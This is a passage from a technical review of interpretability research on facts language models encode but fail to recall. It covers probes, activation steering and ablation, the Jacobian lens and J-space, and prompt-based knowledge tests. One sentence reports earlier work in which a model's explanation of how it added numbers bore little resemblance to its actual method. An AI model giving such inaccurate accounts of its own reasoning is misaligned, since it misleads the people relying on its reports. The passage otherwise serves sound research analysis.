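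If neither effect explains the gap, a misaligned readout seems more likely, meaning that the margin ranks the candidates less accurately than the probe does. The gap could also come from the probe's training on labelled data or from the prompt used for the True judgment.

### Separate directions for the right option and the chosen one

The multiple-choice study looked directly for such a misalignment. For each set of questions, it trained one linear probe to predict the right option (the knowledge probe) and another to predict the option that the model would choose (the prediction probe). Here is how the knowledge probe compared with the model's own choices:

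| Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Its knowledge probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Its knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU STEM (science and maths exams) | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

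The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes, but almost absent on the tests that the paper classes as measuring knowledge. This differs sharply from the result for stored facts in *Inside-Out*. One possible reason is that the questions in *Inside-Out* were about more obscure facts. Another is that this probe's task is harder, since it must identify the right option from a single hidden state instead of scoring one candidate at a time.

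Labelled training may account for much of the gap on BBQ. The right answer to about half of its questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38% to 51%. A probe can learn from its labels that this answer is often right. Adding a constant to that option's logit, wherever it appears in the list, would test how much of the gap comes from another offset.

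The two probes also used different directions in the hidden state. A probe with four options has four lists of coefficients, which together define a small subspace. The average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in the later layers, about the same as for random subspaces. Across eight sets of questions, those with larger angles tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, but Qwen's was not statistically significant.

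The angle between the two subspaces can exaggerate how different they are, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues studied, because hidden states barely vary along most directions. When the paper compared what the two subspaces captured of the actual hidden states, the similarity was 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random subspaces scored at most about 0.2. So the two signals were related even where the subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

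KAPPA, the paper's method for closing the gap, changes the hidden state while the model is answering. It runs both probes, then makes the smallest change that gives the prediction probe the scores the knowledge probe had:

new state = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(knowledge scores − prediction scores)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's coefficients. If the prediction probe gives two options scores of 2 and 1 while the knowledge probe gives them 0 and 3, then on the new state the prediction probe also gives them 0 and 3.

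Applied to six layers, KAPPA raised Llama's score on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen's score rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, which left most of the gap between Qwen and its knowledge probe. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, where options are numbered 1 to 4, also brought Llama's choices on BBQ-Age, where options are lettered A to C, closer to the knowledge probe's. The method therefore did more than raise the logit of a particular answer symbol.

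Like the steering of noun and action pairs, this shows that the later layers respond when someone writes the probe's answer into the hidden state, but not that the answer was unavailable from the logits. The paper compared KAPPA with another steering method and with a decoding method that contrasts the logits of different layers. It did not compare KAPPA with a correction fitted to the options' logits, which is the obvious baseline after the logic study.

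KAPPA had a small effect on answers in free text. Applied to one layer of Qwen with probes trained on multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%. The benefit did carry over to recall, but the one-layer version had raised the multiple-choice score by only 1.8 points. On GSM8k, where Qwen already did well in free text, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.7%.

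## Whether the model can use or report what a probe finds

Later layers don't always use a property that a probe can decode, and even when they do, the model may be unable to report it. For example, a model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to track how many characters are in each line to place the line breaks. The count affects the output, but the model may never represent it in a form it can report.

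Researchers need different tests for whether a model uses a property that a probe finds and whether it can report that property. To test use, they can make the kind of edit Harding proposed, removing the property from the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. To test report, they can ask the model, but a wrong answer may be due to how the question was asked. With a newer method, they search inside the model for directions that make it more likely to say a particular word in many different contexts.

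### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT relies on several grammatical properties when it predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the part of each hidden state that the probe reads. For a probe with a single list of coefficients w, the edit is

new state = h − (w · h / w · w) w

This makes w · h zero, so the probe can no longer predict the property from h. A new probe can often detect the same property along a different direction, so they trained one on the edited states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict the words from the edited states.

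Any large edit might harm the predictions, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. With the words visible in the input, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly before any edit to its last layer.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
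| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the output does not depend on. The probes beat guessing by about 25 points, but removing the boundary information did not harm the output. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because a hidden state in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage as removing the information about relations.

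Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (a rank correlation of 0.085). This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only six properties and uses raw accuracy, which ranks named entities first even though always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on them. Subtracting the score for guessing from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77, which is still not statistically significant with six properties. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to the effect of removal.

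A property can also matter more for some outputs than others. In a separate test, BERT guessed hidden words from their context. Removing basic part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. A model's reliance on a stored fact could similarly vary between questions.

If removing a property changes the model's predictions, the edit may have removed other information too, the problem that Harding raised. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output stage. Accuracy returned to near its old level or above it for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. If removal changes nothing, the model may still be using a nonlinear encoding that the edit left in place, or it may have used the property in an earlier layer. For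 example, when BERT had to guess hidden words, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. Elazar and colleagues deleted information about basic part of speech at one of the first seven layers while the words were visible. Probes on later layers were then only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The next layer might rebuild a deleted fact in the same way.

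### Steering towards the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) added a direction instead of removing one. They used LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the end of a question and candidate answer to predict whether the answer was true. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

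They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed their outputs at every token while the model wrote its answer:

new head output = old head output + ασθ

θ is the chosen direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. They tried several directions, each at its best strength. They scored the answers for being both true and informative, so the model could not score well by always writing "I have no comment".

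| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probe's coefficients | 34.8% |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 42.3% |

The direction the probe learned for telling true answers from false ones was a poor choice for changing what the model wrote. The difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked much better. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the truthfulness score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

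The paper became known for claiming a 40% gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, but this compares recognition with recall. Always answering "false" would have been right about 56% of the time, because TruthfulQA lists more false answers than true ones. Applying the earlier correction with 56% as the chance level reduces the probe's accuracy from 83.3% to about 62%. The researchers also split the question–answer pairs at random, so different answers to the same question can appear in both the training and validation sets.

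Putting worked examples in the prompt is simpler than steering and also did better. Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions either as worked examples or to find the steering directions. The worked examples scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5%. Many of the true answers were therefore inaccessible only under the original prompt, and could be retrieved without access to the hidden states.

The steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't indicate which answer is right. Any fact in a corrected answer must come from the model or the question. The vector may instead make the model less likely to repeat a popular misconception, or more cautious in general. This would help on TruthfulQA, but it is unlikely to help a model that names the wrong band for the Boardwalk question.

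Later results on steering are mixed. KAPPA helped Llama much more than Qwen, and steering along Ying and colleagues' general truth direction made answers slightly worse.

As with the repaired errors on pairs of nouns and actions, successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they normally use it. Li and colleagues' best settings moved each selected head's output by 15 to 20 standard deviations, and a layer's response to such an extreme value is weak evidence of how it uses ordinary variation. Removing a direction is a better test of normal use, although it can also produce states that the model would never reach by itself.

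### Which parts of a truth direction matter

Even if removing a probe's direction changes the output, only some parts of that direction may cause the change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model true and false statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and compared the logits of "True" and "False". Their probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

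They split the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary (16,384 in this case). Each feature has a fixed direction d and a strength f that depends on the text. The probe's score is then approximately

w · h ≈ Σ f (w · d)

The features can be ranked by the size of w · d, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, or by how sensitive the model's True–False margin is to small changes in the feature's strength. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

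Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped between "True" and "False":

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
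| Features with the most effect on the margin for small changes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. This is partly because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. A feature with w · d = 5 and a strength of 0.1 ranks higher by alignment than one with w · d = 1 and a strength of 10, but it adds only 0.5 to the probe's score, while the other adds 10.

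The second row of the table accounts for strength, and those 16 features flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues chose them using only the probe's score, not the model's output. In this experiment, the probe led to features that affect the answer, so the paper's title sounds stronger than its results. The results better support the more specific finding that a probe's coefficients alone are a bad guide to what the model uses.

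Removing the whole direction left about 82% of answers unchanged, even though the probe separated the statements almost perfectly. When the shared features flipped an answer, it nearly always went from "True" to "False" (86 cases against 4). This imbalance partly reflects the model's original answers, which were "True" for 710 of the 800 statements, but the flips still lowered accuracy instead of restoring it. The study covers one model and one layer, and the autoencoder reproduces the hidden states imperfectly, so some of the truth signal may lie outside its features.

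### The Jacobian lens

A direction can affect one particular answer even if the model couldn't put it into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) introduced a method for finding verbalizable directions, meaning ones that tend to make a model say a corresponding word across many contexts. The work was done at Anthropic, and most of the experiments use the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

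The method starts with a small change to a middle layer's hidden state. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and every later one. For a small enough change, the effect is linear, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state per unit of change in one number of the middle state. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables over 1,000 prompts and took the average for each layer ℓ:

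J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), with t′ at or after t

The Jacobian lens then applies the average table, followed by the model's usual final steps:

Jacobian lens: logits = U · norm(J_ℓ h)

As before, U is the output table and norm is the rescaling. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, would give the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the final output. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a hidden state would affect the output on average, including words the model might produce much later.

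Suppose that a small push in one direction raises the logit of "Oasis" by 3 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not associate that direction with saying "Oasis", even though the push has a large effect in every prompt. A push in another direction always raises the logit by 1, so its average effect is 1 and the lens does associate that direction with saying "Oasis".

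Each token in the vocabulary gets one such direction per layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights:

J-space part of h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

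An algorithm searches for the combination that comes closest to h. This combination is the J-space part of h, and the rest is outside the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

### Reporting and swapping concepts

To test whether J-lens vectors affect what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly, and the model wrote "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the hidden states, leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would now have 1 of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model wrote "Rugby" instead.

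They repeated this with other categories, choosing a new item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping J-lens vectors moved the new item into the top five 88% of the time. They also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging out what was common to prompts about many concepts, and split it into two parts. Swapping the part in the J-space succeeded 59% of the time, though that part had only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping the other part succeeded 5% of the time, even after they scaled both parts to the same size. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the other part's success rate fell to zero.

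These results follow partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. The vectors are directions with a large average effect on the words that a model outputs, so changes along them should affect its reports more than equally large changes in other directions. It is more surprising that the same vectors matter for reasoning about things that don't appear in its output.

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the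 answer itself, so the swaps probably didn't work just because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8".

Another experiment applied the same split to probes for the intermediate concept. Each probe's direction was the average of the hidden states from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the concept's J-lens values were held fixed. So most of what these probes read has little effect on the answer unless it also reaches the J-space.

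A concept in the J-space can also be available to many tasks. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps gave the right new answer, which rose to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The poor results for numbers were mostly because the lens had found little of the original number in the hidden state.

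### In use but not available for report

In the next experiments, a model uses information that it does not hold in a reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right place when it continued a passage, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". They then swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties. The answer changed to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

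The model therefore had the count in both cases but brought it into the J-space only when the question required it. A probe might find the count in both cases without revealing this difference.

Information can be in the J-space and still not affect how the model does a task. When the model was given passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked about a famous author in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so it must have been using another representation of the language.

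Gurnee and colleagues also tested what the model could do without most of its J-space. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for tokens that were already likely to come next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on extracting answers from a passage hardly changed. On TriviaQA, which requires recall, the modified Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

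The edit may have treated the two kinds of test differently, so the results may not cleanly separate recognition from recall. It spared only the likely next tokens, but J-lens vectors also represent words the model may say later. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a name may take several tokens, so the edit could have deleted the end of the name before the model reached it. The paper elsewhere lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the TriviaQA result unless those questions require more than one step.

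### What the J-space can hold

About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position, but several vectors can represent one idea. Gurnee and colleagues tested the capacity more directly by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens's top 25 tokens included only about six of the words read so far across all layers in the relevant range, and one or two at any single layer.

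Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animals, nearly all of the 80 animals on the list were in the top 25 at some layer, including those it had not read yet. The model was representing the category through many of its members. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Someone using the lens to look for a stored fact may find "Oasis" after the Boardwalk question, along with "Blur", "Pulp" and a dozen other bands. In that case, the model may have stored only that the answer is a British band from the 1990s. A useful control would be to ask about other clubs and check whether "Oasis" ranks just as highly.

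The model has some control over what enters the J-space. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence correctly, and the lens showed "orange". Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling it to think about the concept, but more often than giving no instruction. When the wording was the stronger "don't think about", the concept reached the lens's top five in nearly all of 40 tests. A word in the lens can therefore reflect the wording of the prompt, even when the user told the model to avoid that concept.

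### Names, relations and early layers

The lens has one vector for each token, so it is better at finding "spider" than "Volvo Buses". Many answers to factual questions are names that span several tokens, and a reader would have to recognise the pieces and work out that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases but expect that these could be improved. If the lens does not find a name, the reason may be only that the vocabulary has no single token for it.

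The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Finding "Oasis" and "gig" together would not show that the model has linked the band to its first performance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack verbalizable content or represent it in a way that the average Jacobian misses. They also can't interpret some readings in later layers.

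The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once, including speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, describe a person's ability to report information as the main practical sign that it has reached the workspace. They see the J-space as a close parallel, but note that 25 active vectors may overstate its capacity, because some are redundant, and that it has no equivalent of the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain.

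Dehaene and Naccache point out that reports can be unreliable. People often give mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, and the two cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which a model's explanation of how it added numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. A model may therefore be able to report the number 46 without being able to report how it found it.

Outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments on Sonnet 4.5 because its weights are not public. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from several experts Anthropic invited to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His response includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so at least those findings are unlikely to be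 peculiar to Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues' main experiments track concepts that the model uses successfully, so they don't show why a model fails to state a fact that a probe can detect. One possibility is that such facts lie mostly outside the J-space. Researchers could test this on questions like those in *Inside-Out*, where a probe ranks the right answer first but the model never produces it. They could split the probe's direction into its J-space part and the remainder, then check which part still ranks the answers correctly. If only the remainder does, the model may encode the fact in a form that it is not disposed to verbalize. If the J-space part alone does, the fact is probably verbalizable, and the failure must have another cause, such as a competing answer with a higher logit.

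## Recovering facts through context, prompting and reasoning

Researchers can also look for inaccessible facts without examining the model's internals, by changing the prompt until the model gives the answer. This works on commercial models with private weights, and it tests recall as long as the new prompt doesn't contain the answer. But a prompt that helps the model retrieve a stored fact may look just like one that makes the answer easier to guess.

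### Why one prompt is not enough

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test of factual knowledge called LAMA. They turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model could fill the gap. They wrote one template by hand for each relation and found that some other templates worked better. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know.

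In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for better prompt templates by collecting phrases from Wikipedia and paraphrasing existing templates. Across 41 relations, the smaller version of BERT scored 31.1% with the hand-written templates, 34.1% with the best single template for each relation, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of many templates. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%.

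In one example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by" with "Intel", but correctly completed "DirectX is created by" with "Microsoft". The change in wording corrected the answer by lowering the probability of "Intel" from about 35% to 10%, while that of "Microsoft" stayed at about 11%.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also found that models hold more knowledge than the best template reveals. But even a single template gives a lower bound on what a model knows only if every right answer comes from stored knowledge. BERT may correctly say that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome without having learned anything about that person.

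Trying many prompts also makes lucky guesses more likely, just as drawing many samples does. Jiang and colleagues generated up to 40 prompts per relation, and their "oracle" score counts a fact as correct if any of those prompts works. Worked examples in the prompt can also raise scores by shifting the threshold between two answers, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B.

### When a prompt learns the answers

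An automatic search for good prompts needs examples of right answers, and it can learn from them. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, adjusted the vectors that a prompt feeds into BERT instead of choosing words, fitting them separately for each relation on facts that did not appear in the test. BERT scored 48.6% this way, up from 42.2% with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of words.

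The training facts contained clues to some of the test answers. A classifier that only counts words, without using a language model, scored 24.6% after training on those facts. It scored 62.0% on questions about manufacturers, because it could learn to match "Chevrolet" in a car's name with Chevrolet as its maker.

Zhong and colleagues then ran their prompt search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no learned facts. The search still found prompts that produced some correct answers, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. AutoPrompt found no prompts that produced correct answers on this network, but it did find some when only the input vectors were random. Even on the trained BERT, one of AutoPrompt's prompts for the position a person held produced "bishop" for everyone in the test.

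To separate learning from recall, they called a test fact "easy" if any of three controls could predict it after training on the same facts. The controls were the word-counting classifier, a BERT with random weights, and a BERT with random input vectors.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
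| Fitted vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The fitted vectors outscored hand-written prompts by 34 points on easy facts but only 9 on hard ones. AutoPrompt outscored them by 27 points on easy facts and about 2 on hard ones. The gains on hard facts are better evidence of recall, although Zhong and colleagues point out that some hard facts may also follow patterns that their controls missed.

### Completing the original passage

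Calderon and colleagues test whether a model encodes a fact by using text that was probably in its training data, so they don't need to fit a prompt. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its members, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A model passes the encoding test if it completes the passage with his name or correctly answers a question about the bassist that follows the same text. It has to respond without thinking, which makes it harder to work out the answer from other facts.

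Four more questions come without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band that Paterson helped to form. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is conversational. The fact counts as known only if the model passes all four, by getting more than half of its gradable answers right each time. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, and sorted the facts into five profiles:

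| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
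| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

By this test, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But Gemini failed to directly recall 26% of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed on 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the strongest models is now recall, not storage. They chose facts that models were likely to have learned, so the 98% and 95% figures don't estimate how much of the world's information these models encode.

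They also conclude from the Gemma models that making a model larger improves storage without necessarily improving access, but access improved a great deal too. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model. Recall failures also became more common, rising from 13.0% of all facts to 31.6%, because the larger model encoded far more facts and a model can fail to recall only what it has encoded.

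### How much the counting rule adds

A model needs to pass only one of two tasks for a fact to count as encoded, but all four questions for it to count as known. Suppose that every task and question has the same 90% pass rate, independently of the others. Then

share encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%
share known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

This gives a gap of 33 points even though the passage doesn't help. With a pass rate of 92.2%, the same calculation would give 72.4% of facts known without thinking, matching Gemini 3 Pro, and 99.4% encoded, close to the 98.1% that Calderon and colleagues found.

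Results on different questions about the same fact are not independent. If a model that passed one question always passed the others, the counting rule would create no gap. GPT-5's results give some idea of how much they overlap. Without thinking, it passed both direct questions on 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions on 74.0%. It would pass all four on 61% of encoded facts if the two results were independent, and on 74% if they overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure is about 65%, which is much closer to the figure for independence.

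The direct questions have the same answers as the encoding tasks, so they make a fairer comparison than the full set of four, which includes reverse questions. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question on 17% of encoded facts, about half the 35% on which it failed at least one of the four. That is still a substantial gap, but much of the 35% comes from also requiring the reverse answer. Knowing that Paterson was Love and Money's bassist is arguably a different ability from being able to name the band when given his name.

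The 17% figure still requires success on both wordings. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between the wordings and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. However, they compared overall success rates, which can be equal even if the wordings fail on different facts. If each wording fails on a different 10 facts out of 100, both have a 90% success rate, but only 80 facts succeed on both.

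They also varied the share of answers that had to be right, up to 99%, which with eight samples means every gradable answer. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so most of those facts passed the encoding test by more than a narrow margin. But even under the stricter threshold, encoding requires passing only one of two questions while recall requires passing all four, and recall failures become more common when each of the four requires a perfect score. A cleaner test would compare the pass rate on a direct question with the pass rate on the same question after the passage.

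### Rare and reversed facts

Rare and popular facts differ more in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The researchers argue that models often store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

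The counting rule also exaggerates this contrast. If the four questions were independent, pass rates of 89% and 96% per question would produce recall rates of about 63% and 85%. Under the "one of two" rule, the same pass rates would produce encoding rates of about 99% and 100%. So a 7-point difference on single questions could look like a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

The failure that Berglund and colleagues studied also occurs with ordinary Wikipedia facts. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the questions were reversed. When the same questions came with four options, the reverse versions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Guessing can't explain this, because a model choosing at random would get more than half of eight answers right only about 3% of the time.

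Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. The answer options allow a simpler explanation. A model that sees "Love and Money" among them can recall the bassist from the band's name, which is the direction it learned, and check whether his name matches the one in the question. It could then recognise the answer without having stored any association from Paterson to the band.

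Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the options are worded. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions by about 12% to 13% in three small models.

### Clues in the passage

The passage may help a model either retrieve the answer or guess it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing when they selected facts. Their instructions reject "South Africa" as the missing words after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", because someone could infer it from the city without knowing the airline.

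But the instructions also call for passages that point strongly to a single answer, which can make the answer easier to guess. For example, the instructions rate "banana plants" as an excellent choice for completing a sentence about what Panama disease infects. A model might get that right if it knew only that the disease affects a plant and that Panama grows bananas.

Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B encoded only about 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't infer the answer from most passages. Gemini 3 Pro has far more general knowledge to combine with a clue, so it may guess much better. Testing it on similar passages about invented facts, or about events after its training ended, would show whether it does.

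### Why thinking could help with a one-step fact

Thinking has an obvious use in arithmetic, but naming the band that first played at the Boardwalk doesn't seem to require any working out. Calderon and colleagues consider three ways it might help:

- The model's answers may become more varied, so that at least one sample is more likely to be right.
- The model may infer the answer from other facts, for example by considering which bands came from Manchester.
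- The text it writes may help it recall the fact itself.

More varied answers should make a model more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all eight right. Thinking improved both results in models specially trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so greater variety can't be the main reason it helped them. Three Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, got at least one answer right more often but nearly all eight right less often.

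To separate recall from inference, Calderon and colleagues compared how much thinking helped with facts a model had encoded and facts it had not. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models did not know directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues argue that if thinking mainly helped a model infer answers from other facts, it should also help when the target fact is not encoded.

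This comparison has a weakness, because the two groups also differ in difficulty. A fact counts as encoded but unknown even if the model fails only one of the four questions, in which case thinking has to correct only that answer. Facts count as not encoded if the model missed them even when given the whole passage, so they should be harder to recover by any method. There were also few of these facts, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing facts for which the model failed the same number of questions would be more informative.

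Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. We would expect the smaller gap if the model listed possible bands while thinking and checked each one in the direction it learned, but the result doesn't show that it did.

### Filler text and recalled facts

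*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested more directly what the intermediate text contributes, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions. The other half came from EntityQuestions and covered the same four relations as *Inside-Out*, such as who produces a product or wrote a book.

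They sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of the n samples are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers among 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%.

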